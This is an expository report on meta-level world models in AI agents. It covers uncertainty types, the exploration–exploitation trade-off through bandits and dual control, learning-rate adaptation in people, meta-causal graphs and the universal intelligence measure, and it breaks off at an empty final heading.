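# Meta-level world models in AI agents: uncertainty, exploration and the capacity to learn

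## Agents, environments and world models

A meta-level world model is an agent's representation of how environments can differ, of how unsure the agent is about the one it is in, or of its own learning. While an ordinary world model predicts what will follow from an action, a meta-level one also helps the agent judge what it would learn by acting and whether learning it is worthwhile. An agent here is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, from the controller of a chemical plant to a language model that runs commands on a computer. The ideas come from control theory, statistics and reinforcement learning (the study of how agents learn behaviour by trial and error), and much of the vocabulary is older than the systems people now apply it to.

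### The loop of action and observation

At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. The environment is everything the agent acts on and observes, and is described by how observations and rewards depend on past actions. *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, gives a small example. An agent in state 65 takes action 2, receives a reward of 7 and lands in state 15. There it takes action 1, receives a reward of -4 and returns to state 65. It tries action 2 again, and this time the reward is 5 and the next state is 44. It is normal for the same action in the same state to lead to different results, but the survey's model requires the probabilities of those results to stay the same over time.

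A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) uses the general form $\pi(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability that the agent takes action $a_t$ after the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, which contains all observations and actions up to that moment.

An environment is usually described as a Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines as a tuple $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $R(s, a, s')$ is the reward for that move. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If the agent sees only part of the state, the process is partially observable, and the agent has to infer the rest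 from its history.

In a known, fully observable environment, a policy can ignore the history and look only at the current state. Zhu points out that in an unknown environment, the history is useful even if the agent sees the whole state, because past transitions are evidence about which environment it is in.

The last symbol, $\gamma$, is the discount factor, a number from 0 up to 1 that sets how much future reward counts now. An agent that discounts tries to maximise

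$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps ahead and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over everything random. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. One can read $\gamma$ as an interest rate, as the probability of surviving another step, or simply as a device that keeps an infinite sum finite; Kaelbling and colleagues mention all of these. They also show how much hangs on the choice. In one of their examples the agent picks among three actions, one of which leads to a modest reward soon and the others to larger rewards later. An agent that counts only the next five steps values the three at 6, 0 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and no end date, the values become 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second action wins. An agent that cares only about its average reward in the long run should take the third.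 The environment is identical in each case. This matters for anything to do with learning, since an agent pays for information now and collects the benefit later.

### World models

A world model is a predictor of what follows from actions. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the modern use to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that he trained to predict future inputs from earlier pairs of inputs and actions. Their own formula is

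$$p_\theta(s_{t+1}, o_{t+1}, r_t \mid s_t, a_t),$$

a probability distribution over the next state, the next observation and the reward, given the current state and the chosen action. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the parameters that training adjusts. The action on the right of the bar is what separates a world model from a plain forecast. It lets an agent compare what would happen if it turned left with what would happen if it turned right, before it does either. By feeding each prediction back in as the next starting point, the agent can also try out a long plan without executing any of it.

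Planning with a world model becomes less reliable as plans get longer, because prediction errors compound. If each predicted step has a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, a chain of fifty steps is entirely right only about 60% of the time. An agent that optimises hard against such a model can end up exploiting the model's mistakes. "Model-free" reinforcement learning methods avoid this problem by learning a policy, or estimates of how much reward each action leads to, directly from experience, but they cannot try out plans in a model before acting.

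A world model does not have to reproduce what the agent observes. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, predicted only the quantities needed for planning, such as reward, without reconstructing the board or screen. Zidan and colleagues cite its superhuman play in Go, chess, shogi and Atari games as evidence that this is enough.

The term is used more loosely than the formula suggests. Zhu calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and finds it applied to video generators, learned simulators and even policies, because a policy may contain a model implicitly. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes the same range of uses in robotics, then adopts a narrower sense, a predictive model of how a system evolves under actions. This report uses that narrower sense from here on. It includes DeepMind's Genie, which generates scenes that a user can steer, but excludes a program that continues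 a video clip without taking actions as input. Whether a good enough policy must contain such a predictor is a substantive question that a definition should not settle.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

The formula for a world model assumes that the correct probabilities are known. An agent in a new environment does not know them, and its ignorance of them differs from the randomness that the probabilities describe.

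An observer who is handed a bent coin does not know how often it lands heads. This is epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more evidence could remove, and tossing the coin many times will remove nearly all of it. Even an observer who knew that the coin lands heads exactly 60% of the time could not predict the next toss with certainty. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains however much anyone learns. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), which uses the same example, adds that estimates of the bias improve only with the square root of the number of tosses, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times the data.

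A single probability does not show whether uncertainty comes from chance or from missing knowledge. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer 50% in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the source of the uncertainty may be irrelevant to a person who must answer at once. It matters when the decision can wait, or when some available action would reduce the uncertainty.

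The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on how we describe the situation. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that full knowledge of a coin's physical state would make a toss more predictable, so some of the uncertainty that seemed aleatoric would turn out to be epistemic. The distinction becomes clear once we specify what the agent could observe.

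A more troublesome objection concerns the word "remove". Many writers in machine learning define epistemic uncertainty as the part that shrinks with more training data. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case where that definition fails. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At one location, every observation is a fair coin flip unrelated to the bit, while at another, every observation equals the bit. A learner whose data all come from the first location knows no more about the bit after a million observations than it did at the start, yet a single observation at the second would reveal it. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on what evidence the learner can gather. A passive learner has no control over this, but an agent's actions help decide which evidence it receives. "More evidence could remove it" must therefore refer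 to any evidence that could in principle be obtained, which need not be more of the same kind.

### A slot machine of unknown payout

The standard toy problem for studying these ideas is a slot machine. Each pull independently pays 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise pays 0, and the player does not know $p$. The environment has only one state and the entire world model is the number $p$, so all that is left to study is the player's uncertainty about $p$.

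Bayesian statistics represents this uncertainty by probabilities over hypotheses. The prior, $P(p)$, holds the probabilities before any observation, and the posterior, $P(p \mid D)$, holds them after the data $D$. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(p \mid D) \propto P(D \mid p)\,P(p).$$

In words, each hypothesis gains or loses weight according to how probable it made the data.

Take a uniform prior, on which every value of $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. The expected payout of the first pull is then 1/2. If the player pulls once and wins, each value of $p$ gets weight in proportion to $p$, because a generous machine was more likely to produce a win. Rescaled so that the total is 1, the posterior density is $2p$, and the expected payout becomes

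$$\int_0^1 p \cdot 2p \, dp = \frac{2}{3}.$$

If the first pull loses instead, the density is $2(1-p)$ and the expected payout falls to 1/3. Kaelbling and colleagues give the general rule that the expected payout after $w$ wins in $n$ pulls is $(w+1)/(n+2)$.

One pull has moved the estimate a long way because the player knew nothing beforehand. Later pulls move it less. After 60 wins in 100 pulls, the estimate is 61/102, or about 0.60, and another win or loss shifts it by less than 0.01.

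Both kinds of uncertainty can also be calculated for this machine. Given the player's current beliefs about $p$, the variance of the next payout is the sum of an aleatoric part, the expected value of $p(1-p)$, and an epistemic part, the variance of $p$. Before the first pull the total is 1/4, of which 1/6 is aleatoric and 1/12 epistemic. After those 100 pulls the total is still about 0.240, but only 0.002 of it is epistemic. The player has lost nearly all of the epistemic uncertainty but can predict the next payout hardly any better than before.

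To choose between machines the player needs a standard for how well the choosing went. The most common one is regret, the reward lost compared with a policy that knew the true environment from the start. Over $T$ pulls, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$\rho_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (x_t^* - x_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the reward that the agent received on pull $t$, and $x_t^*$ is the reward that the best action, the one with the highest expected reward, would have brought on that pull. Put a second machine beside the first, and let everyone know that it pays half the time. If the unknown machine in fact pays with probability 0.7, every pull of the familiar one costs 0.2 in expectation. A player who tries the unknown machine once, loses, lowers the estimate to 1/3 and spends the other 99 pulls on the familiar machine incurs an expected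 regret of 19.8 on those pulls. The player never finds out. Computing regret takes knowledge of the true $p$, so it is a measure for someone judging the agent from outside.

Kaelbling and colleagues prefer regret to a guarantee that the agent will eventually behave optimally, because regret includes mistakes made at any time. An agent that soon reaches 99% of the best performance and stays there may well be more useful than one that reaches 100% after a very long time.

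### Dual control

The Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum posed the general problem in 1960 and named it dual control. A controller acting on a partly known process has to steer it towards a target and also disturb it a little to gain information for steering it better later. These two jobs can conflict, because a stronger disturbance usually reveals more about the process but makes current control worse.

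Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, work through about the smallest case that shows the conflict. A quantity $x$ should be at zero. At each step it changes according to

$$x_{k+1} = a x_k + b u_k + \xi_k,$$

where $u_k$ is the push that the controller applies and $\xi_k$ is random noise. The controller knows $a$ but not $b$, the effect of a push. Its current probabilities for $b$ form a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The crude approach, certainty equivalence, treats the mean as if it were the truth and pushes by $-a\mu x/(U + \mu^2)$, where $U$ is a penalty on effort. Any learning that results is accidental, and when the estimate is poor the controller may overshoot badly. A more careful controller minimises the expected cost of the next step, uncertainty included, and pushes by

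$$u = -\frac{a \mu x}{U + \sigma^2 + \mu^2}.$$

The extra $\sigma^2$ in the denominator makes the cautious controller push less when the effect of a push is more uncertain, which can prevent it from learning. Let $a$, $x$, $U$, $\mu$ and the noise variance all equal 1, and let $\sigma^2$ be 100, so that it is very uncertain whether a push moves $x$ up or down. The certainty-equivalence controller pushes by −0.5, which reduces $\sigma^2$ to about 4. The cautious controller pushes by about −0.01, which reduces $\sigma^2$ only to 99. Because such a small push provides little information about its effect, the uncertainty remains high and the controller continues to push very little. Control theorists call this the turn-off phenomenon.

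The cautious rule is still optimal when only one step remains, because the controller has no later decision that new information could improve. Klenske and Hennig find that with two steps remaining, the expected cost of the first push is lowest at points on either side of zero, so the best first move is to disturb the system deliberately.

In some problems, probing gains nothing. If the dynamics are linear and known, and the controller sees the state only through noise that follows a bell curve, its actions don't affect how accurately it can estimate the state. With the usual quadratic costs, it is then optimal to act as though the best estimate were the true state. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) describes how control theory turned to characterising such cases because the general problem had proved so hard. Feldbaum's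 solution in principle was dynamic programming, which works backwards from the final step to find the best action at each earlier one, but the calculation is generally intractable. Even in the small system above, the expected cost with two steps to go has no closed form.

Reinforcement learning researchers later took up the same problem, and according to Klenske and Hennig, Feldbaum's dual control is what machine learning now calls Bayesian reinforcement learning. The agent plans from its own uncertainty as well as the physical state. The best action is the one with the highest expected reward over the whole period, averaged over the possible world models. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that such an agent needs no separate rule for when to investigate and when to steer.

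## What makes a world model meta-level

A controller that disturbs a system to learn about it must predict how the system will respond, estimate how wrong that prediction might be, and estimate how much a disturbance would improve the prediction. In everyday speech, both estimates count as "knowing what you don't know", but an agent can have one without the other.

### Four things an agent may represent

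Take an agent in front of a slot machine. It may represent:

1. how this environment works, for example that this machine pays out 70% of the time;
2. how environments of this kind vary, for example that most machines in this casino are either very generous or very mean;
3. how unsure it is about this one, for example that the 70% rests on ten pulls and could easily be 50%;
4. how its own beliefs and skills will change with experience, for example that another hundred pulls would bring the estimate to within about ten points of the truth.

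A model of how this environment works is object-level. The other three representations are meta-level because they concern the range of possible environments, the agent's knowledge or the agent's learning.

A complicated model can still be object-level. A weather simulator with millions of variables is object-level if it produces a forecast without indicating how far to trust it. Using probabilities does not make a model meta-level either, because a statement like "this coin lands heads 60% of the time" is about the coin, not about how far to trust the model.

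The controllers that Klenske and Hennig compared differ in which of these representations they have. The certainty-equivalence controller acts on an object-level estimate alone, and the cautious one also represents the uncertainty in that estimate. Only the controller that looks two steps ahead also represents its own future learning.

Other combinations are possible. A factory inspector may know exactly how the machines in a production run vary and then read one machine's setting off a dial, leaving no uncertainty about it. Someone who has learned four languages may predict fairly well how long a fifth will take without knowing a word of it. That person has a forecast of learning capacity (how much an agent could improve with a given amount of experience and computation) but no object-level model of the language.

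### Learning how fast to learn

Knowing how environments vary can greatly affect an agent's learning, even when it doesn't affect the agent's first prediction. A simple calculation with a hierarchical Bayesian model can show this. Such a model assigns probabilities to hypotheses about each environment and about the population the environments come from.

Suppose an agent enters a casino and considers two hypotheses about its slot machines equally likely. Under $H_1$, each machine either always wins or always loses, with equal chance. Under $H_2$, every pull of every machine is a fair toss.

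It pulls the first machine three times and wins every time. Under $H_1$ the probability of this was 1/2, the chance that the machine is a winning one. Under $H_2$ it was 1/8. The machine therefore favours $H_1$ by 4 to 1, and three losses would have favoured it by just as much. Four more machines also give the same result three times running, some all wins and some all losses. Together the five machines give

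$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \left(\frac{1/2}{1/8}\right)^5 = 1024.$$

The agent now walks up to a sixth machine. Its probability of winning the first pull is 1/2, exactly what it was before the agent had touched anything, because both hypotheses give that figure. Then it pulls and wins. The probability of winning the next pull becomes

$$\frac{1024}{1025}\cdot 1 + \frac{1}{1025}\cdot\frac{1}{2} \approx 0.9995.$$

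If the agent had come to this machine first, the same win would have raised the probability only to 0.75. The agent learned from the fifteen earlier pulls that one pull would be enough to find out whether the sixth machine would pay, but it learned nothing about what the answer would be.

After the first five machines, the variance of the sixth machine's first payout is 0.25, of which about 0.2498 is epistemic. If the agent believed $H_2$, all of the 0.25 would be aleatoric, and more pulls would not reduce it.

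The agent can also forecast its own beliefs. Before pulling the lever, it can calculate that its estimate will soon be close to 0 or close to 1. An ideal Bayesian needs only its hypotheses and Bayes' rule to make this forecast. An agent that updates imperfectly, say by gradual adjustments to a neural network, also needs facts about itself to predict how quickly it will improve.

Real machines are rarely all or nothing, and a single machine that won once and lost once would rule out $H_1$ altogether. A gentler version lets the payout probability $p$ vary from machine to machine with a density proportional to $p^{a-1}(1-p)^{a-1}$. When $a$ is small, most machines pay nearly always or nearly never. When $a$ is large, most pay about half the time. After $w$ wins in $n$ pulls of one machine, the expected payout is

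$$\frac{w+a}{n+2a}.$$

Setting $a=1$ gives the uniform prior and the $(w+1)/(n+2)$ rule from before. A first win raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.99 if $a=0.01$, to 0.67 if $a=1$, and to 0.502 if $a=100$. On the $k$-th pull, the estimate moves a fraction $1/(2a+k)$ of the way towards the new result, and this fraction is the learning rate.

Any agent with a prior represents, in a weak sense, how environments vary. The uniform prior is an assumption about that variation, but the player who uses it cannot revise it, so after five all-or-nothing machines the player would approach the sixth exactly as it approached the first. An agent that treats $a$ as unknown can apply what it learns from one machine to the next, even though the machines don't share a payout rate.

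### Jumps, drifts and outliers

Those machines never changed. When an environment does change, the right learning rate also depends on the way it changes. Psychologists often describe learning by a delta rule,

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \alpha\,(\text{observation} - \text{old estimate}),$$

where the difference in brackets is the prediction error and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha=0$ the learner ignores the observation, and with $\alpha=1$ it throws away everything earlier. If the quantity drifts a little at every step, a steady, moderate rate works well. If it stays put for long periods and then jumps, the learner should largely ignore small errors and respond fully to large ones. If the largest errors are isolated outliers, the learner should ignore those.

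Suppose a learner sees observations that scatter around a known direction on a circle with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, but 15% of the time the next one comes from anywhere on the circle. By Bayes' rule, an error of 10 degrees has about a 2% chance of being one of these unusual events. At 30 degrees the chance is about even, and at 50 degrees it exceeds 99.9%. After a 50-degree error, the learner can be sure that something odd has happened. It should move its estimate by 50 degrees if the oddity will last, and not at all if it won't. That one error contains no information about which is true, so the learner also needs to know what kind of environment it is in.

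In the task from *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning*, participants placed a shield on a circle to block balls fired from a cannon at its centre. In one condition, the cannon kept its aim for an unpredictable time, then switched to a random new direction. In the other, its aim drifted slowly, and occasionally a ball landed at a random point on the circle. A ball that lands far from the shield is surprising in both conditions, but people should learn from it only in the first, where it probably means the cannon's aim has changed.

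Li, Marble and colleagues (2026), in *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization*, used colours in place of cannonballs. On each trial people saw two coloured patches, reproduced them from memory and predicted the next pair. In one condition the colours jumped with probability 0.15, and in the other they drifted slowly, with outliers occurring at the same probability. Extreme errors moved people's predictions more in the jump condition. After both probable jumps and probable outliers, pupils dilated more and an early part of the brain's electrical response to surprise was stronger. But a larger reaction went with more learning in the jump condition and less in the outlier condition, so surprise alone did not set the learning rate.

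*Neural encoding of task-dependent errors during adaptive learning* reports a related contrast. Participants switched their choice after nearly every error in an unstable environment, but in a noisy one they ignored many errors and were slower to notice real changes.

Li and colleagues told their participants which structure applied in each block. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that people can use knowledge of how environments change, but it cannot show that people learn this without being told. In *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, Simoens, Verguts and Braem (2024) did not tell participants how the environments differed. Participants gambled in two casinos with two slot machines each. In one casino the better machine stayed the same for a whole block of trials, while in the other it changed every 16 to 24 trials. Each trial took place in a randomly chosen casino.

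In all three experiments, models with separate fixed learning rates for the two casinos fitted people's choices better than a model with one rate that rises and falls with recent errors. The separate rates were estimated to be higher in the volatile casino. Frequent reversals produce frequent errors, so people could seem to learn faster there just because they speed up for a while after a run of errors, without knowing that the casinos differ. The random alternation and the model comparison count against this explanation. The machines were new in every block, so memories of particular machines cannot explain the difference in learning rates either.

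In the third experiment, with 129 participants, Simoens and colleagues then made the two casinos equally volatile without telling participants. If people had attached a learning rate to each casino, some difference should have remained. There was a 0.905 probability that people still learned faster from disappointing results in the formerly volatile casino, but only a 0.312 probability that they learned faster from good ones. After the first reversal, people also switched machines somewhat sooner in that casino, but this analysis was exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons. The researchers had doubled the planned sample because the first half was inconclusive, and the second half produced similar results. People seem to associate each casino with a learning rate during training, but it remains unclear how firmly they hold that association once the casinos stop differing.

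### Models of changing causes

The change in the casinos affected which machine paid better. Sometimes a deeper change alters which things affect which others. For example, pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. An agent that pools its experience of locked and unlocked doors may conclude that pushing works about half the time, which is wrong in both cases.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World*, propose a model that keeps the conditions apart. Their Meta-Causal Graph has two parts,

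$$\mathcal{MG} = \left(\{\mathcal{G}_u\}_{u\in U},\; C\right).$$

Each $\mathcal{G}_u$ is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. Each label $u$ stands for a condition, called a meta state, and the graphs for any two conditions must differ by at least one arrow. The function $C$ maps the state of the environment to the condition that holds there. For the door, the condition depends on whether the lock is on, and it determines whether the graph has an arrow from "push" to "open".

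The agent has to learn both parts. A neural network turns each state into a point and assigns it to the nearest of several learned prototypes, one per condition. A second network gives, for each condition, the probability $\hat{M}_u[i,j]$ that variable $i$ influences variable $j$. The agent then gets a curiosity reward for being in a state $x$ where these probabilities are undecided:

$$R = \sum_{i,j} H\!\left(\hat{M}_{C(x)}[i,j]\right).$$

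$H$ is entropy, which is 1 bit for an arrow with probability 0.5 and about 0.08 bits for one with probability 0.99. To test an arrow, the agent sets one variable to a chosen value and checks whether that changes its predictions of the others.

Zhao and colleagues used a simulated environment whose causal graph depends on the state of its objects. They corrupted some of the variables and measured how well each model predicted unfamiliar states. With two corrupted variables, their agent was right 63% of the time in one version of the task, against 58% for the best earlier method. The standard deviations over eight runs were 14 and 10 points, so this lead is uncertain. Simplified versions of their agent also did slightly better than the full one in a couple of settings. The result for the number of conditions seems more reliable. Accuracy fell markedly when the model had fewer conditions than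 the environment contained, while extra ones did little harm.

Much of the Meta-Causal Graph is object-level, despite its name. If the agent can see the lock, then "a push opens a door only if it is unlocked" is an ordinary prediction from state and action. Zhao and colleagues assume that the complete graph never changes, so it describes variation within one environment. The meta-level part is the set of probabilities on the arrows, which represent the agent's uncertainty and guide its exploration. The agent does not forecast its own learning, because its reward depends on how uncertain it is now and not on how much a test would reduce that uncertainty. It could therefore keep collecting reward for an arrow it cannot test. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that no intervention can reach certain states and that real interventions use up resources, and they leave both problems to later work.

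An earlier formalism comes closer to representing a condition that the agent must infer. In *Systems with Switching Causal Relations*, Willig, Tobiasch and colleagues (2024) record the type of each influence as well as its presence, and describe the switches between conditions as a finite-state machine, a list of conditions with rules for moving from one to another. In their example, two agents play tag. Each agent's position always affects the other's, so a plain causal graph looks the same whoever is "it". Only the type of influence changes, between "chasing" and "escaping". An observer who knows the rules can infer the type from two successive snapshots of the positions, but not from one. Between the two snapshots, an agent needs to represent its uncertainty about who is "it".

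### Hard cases

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 has no world model, because it predicts nothing. An engineer chose its thresholds using knowledge of rooms and people. A better device might have an object-level model that estimates how fast its room warms up, so that it can start the heating early enough for the room to be warm by seven. The device would have a meta-level model if it also stored how heating times differ between stone houses and small flats, and used the first cold morning to work out which type of home it was in.

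In much of machine learning, people, rather than the system itself, hold the knowledge of how the system learns. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) object that engineers choose the data, the objective and the order of training. They propose that the agent do this job itself, with a component called System M that would signal it to switch between learning by observation and learning by action. The signal would be meta-level if it depended on what the agent could learn from each, but not if it came from a timer that alternated between the two.

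A learner with a fixed learning rate is object-level, but it is harder to classify because whoever chose the rate built in a meta-level assumption about how the world changes. A rate of 0.2, for example, is exactly right for a price that drifts each day with a variance one-twentieth that of the noise. The learner can neither revise this assumption nor detect that it has failed, and no quantity inside it represents its uncertainty. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* gives the example of a share price that varies around \$10 and then abruptly around \$20. A delta-rule learner with a rate of 0.2 does well until the jump, but five observations later its estimate is still more than \$3 too low on average.

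A learning rate can also rise after surprises and fall again when predictions improve. *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities* describes the same pattern in an optimal learner, which speeds up when it infers that a change has just occurred and then slows down to steady its estimate. A rule that simply ties the rate to the size of recent errors can imitate this as long as large errors mean jumps. When large errors are outliers, the rule raises the rate when it should lower it, so every stray observation shifts its estimate too far. The rule has a crude measure of uncertainty but no representation of how environments vary. The people in Li and colleagues' experiment, who responded differently to surprises in the two conditions, had both.

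The last awkward case is an agent that says "I am unsure" and carries on as before. If it says this equally often when it is right and when it is wrong, the statement carries no information about its accuracy. If the statement tracks its accuracy well, the agent has usable information about its own uncertainty, but that information may affect only what it says. Carrying on as before does not prove this. An agent that believes $H_2$ should be unsure about every pull and should give up nothing to investigate, and even a good investigator has no reason to gather information that cannot improve any remaining decision. A fairer test is to vary how much the agent could learn and what it must give up to learn it, and check whether its behavior changes.

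### Explicit representation or behaviour alone

These cases raise a dispute about what it takes for an agent to have a meta-level model. On one view, some identifiable part of the agent must represent uncertainty, variation or learning. On the other, the agent only has to behave as if it had such a model. Zhu's remark that a policy may implicitly contain a world model fits the second view, as does much of the psychology. For example, an approximate Bayesian model could account for the behaviour of participants in *Neural encoding of task-dependent errors during adaptive learning*, but this does not establish what their brains computed.

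Two learners estimate the share price. One always uses a learning rate of 0.2. The other is Bayesian and assumes that the price drifts with a variance of 0.05 a day and that the noise has a variance of 1. Once the Bayesian learner has seen enough prices, its learning rate also settles at 0.2, and from then on the two learners' estimates agree. By the behavioural standard, they now seem to represent the same things, although only the Bayesian learner keeps track of its uncertainty.

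A defender of the behavioural view can answer that nobody has watched the two learners for long enough. Suppose the next price arrives ten days after the last. The Bayesian's uncertainty has grown in the meantime, so it gives the new price a weight of 0.41, while the other learner still gives it 0.2. Behaviour can therefore distinguish the two if someone thinks of the right situation to test, but another rival explanation may survive each test. Simoens and colleagues' participants may have estimated how volatile each casino was and adjusted their learning accordingly, or they may equally have picked up a habit of switching quickly in one casino because that brought rewards. Announcing a change in volatility would help distinguish these explanations, since an estimate can change at once whereas a habit needs practice.

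Requiring an explicit representation is practical because a researcher can then find and correct errors, such as a wrong arrow in a Meta-Causal Graph. But if "explicit" means that a designer labelled the variable, the requirement excludes brains, as well as recurrent networks that learn to track uncertainty through training alone.

Willig and colleagues face a similar question about whether their meta-causal states control the system or only label what it is doing. They give an example of each but no general criterion. When a state is only a label, changing it does not change the system's equations. A researcher can apply the same test to an agent by finding an internal quantity that rises and falls with the agent's uncertainty, altering it, and checking whether the agent then explores more or learns faster. If it does, the agent is using the quantity as a representation of its uncertainty,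 whether or not anyone designed it. If its behavior does not change, the quantity may be only a by-product, or the agent may also hold the same information elsewhere.

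## Skill in one environment and the ability to learn new ones

An agent's score in a familiar environment is weak evidence that it can learn, because a fixed habit can earn the same score. Suppose food is always at the left end in half of all corridors and always at the right end in the other half. An agent gets ten trials in one corridor and earns a reward of 1 each time it walks to the end with the food. One policy always goes left, while another goes left first and switches sides whenever it finds nothing.

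The policy that always goes left earns 10 in a left corridor and 0 in a right one, a mean of 5. The policy that switches earns 10 in a left corridor and 9 in a right one, where it uses one trial to find out which corridor it is in, so its mean is 9.5.

In a left corridor, though, the two policies make exactly the same moves, so no number of trials there could distinguish them. Training only in left corridors would therefore not favor the policy that can adapt.

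An agent built for a single environment $\mu$ should have the policy $\pi$ that maximises $V_\mu^\pi$, its expected total reward there. An agent built for a class of environments should instead maximise

$$\sum_{\mu} w(\mu)\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the weight of each environment, for example how often the agent will meet it. A policy that does well on this sum can still lose to a specialist in a particular environment. Suppose that in one corridor the food is on the left 90% of the time, at random on each trial. Always going left earns 9 on average. The switching policy keeps returning to wherever the food last was, and earns only 8.28. A designer who knows that the agent will never leave this corridor should not build in the switching.

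### No free lunch

The switching policy did well in the first example because the food stayed where it was. Over ten trials there are $2^{10} = 1024$ possible sequences of left and right, and that example gave weight to only two of them. Suppose all 1,024 get equal weight. After any number of trials, the food is on the left next time in exactly half of the sequences that fit what the agent has seen. Every policy therefore has a 1/2 chance of finding food on every trial and averages 5, whether or not it learns. If the food alternates, starting on the right, the switching policy goes to the wrong side every time and earns 0, while always going left earns 5.

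This is a simple case of the "no free lunch" result that, without assumptions about which environments are likely, no learner beats another on average. Equal weights amount to a strong belief, even though they look neutral. An agent would assign them if it were certain that each placement was a fair coin toss, in which case the past holds no information about the future. Learning can still help in the real world, but anyone who claims that one agent learns better than another has to specify which environments count and how much weight each one gets.

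### Weighting environments by simplicity

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed weights meant to suit any agent at all. They define intelligence informally as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formally as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi.$$

The set $E$ contains every environment whose probabilities a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies it on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 30 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 40.

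Since $E$ is infinite, the environments cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight, following Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but hardly anyone would call that the intelligent answer. In the corridor, "always left" has a very short description, while a sequence of a thousand placements without any pattern takes about a thousand bits to describe. Regular sequences therefore count for far more than they would under equal weights, and an agent that exploits regularity scores higher.

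An agent that excels in only one environment scores badly on this measure. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, collects nearly all the available reward in one fairly complex environment and little elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, follows the table 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. That learner misses patterns involving its own previous move, such as in a game that rewards only alternating between up and down. A version with a longer memory can exploit these patterns and ranks higher still.

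The main objection is that the measure depends on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the machine alters every description length by at most a fixed number of bits, which should be small for reasonable machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that this bound limits changes in the measure much less than it seems to. In one possible world, an agent that goes left on its first move gets the maximum reward forever, and one that goes right never gets any. If the reference machine gives this world weight 0.999 and everything else shares the remaining 0.001, both corridor policies score above 0.999. A policy that follows the same switching rule but starts on the right scores below 0.001, however well it learns in every other environment. This reversal only requires the new machine to make the other descriptions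 about ten bits longer.

Leike and Hutter prove that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine. AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on its own machine, can score close to the minimum on another.

Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a "natural" machine, which weakens the reply that the problematic machines are obviously rigged and that a natural one would give sensible results. Markus Müller looked for a stable average over machines, based on how easily each simulates the others, and found that none exists, as Leike and Hutter discuss. Requiring the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. A more modest reply is to choose a machine, state the choice, and treat scores as relative to it, just as the 9.5 in the corridor example is relative to an even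 mix of corridors. This gives up the claim to universality but keeps a usable definition.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for weighting them. The no free lunch theorems give this objection some force, because a preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about which environments matter. They also imply that a critic who wants to rank learners must replace that preference with another assumption.

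The measure is also hard to apply, because no program can compute $K$ in general. Legg and Hutter accept this and present their formula as a definition, not a test. Legg and Veness (2011) later tried to build a practical test from it in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The underlying theory still has influential supporters. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, treats the theory as describing the endpoint of machine intelligence.

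### Counting what the agent already knew

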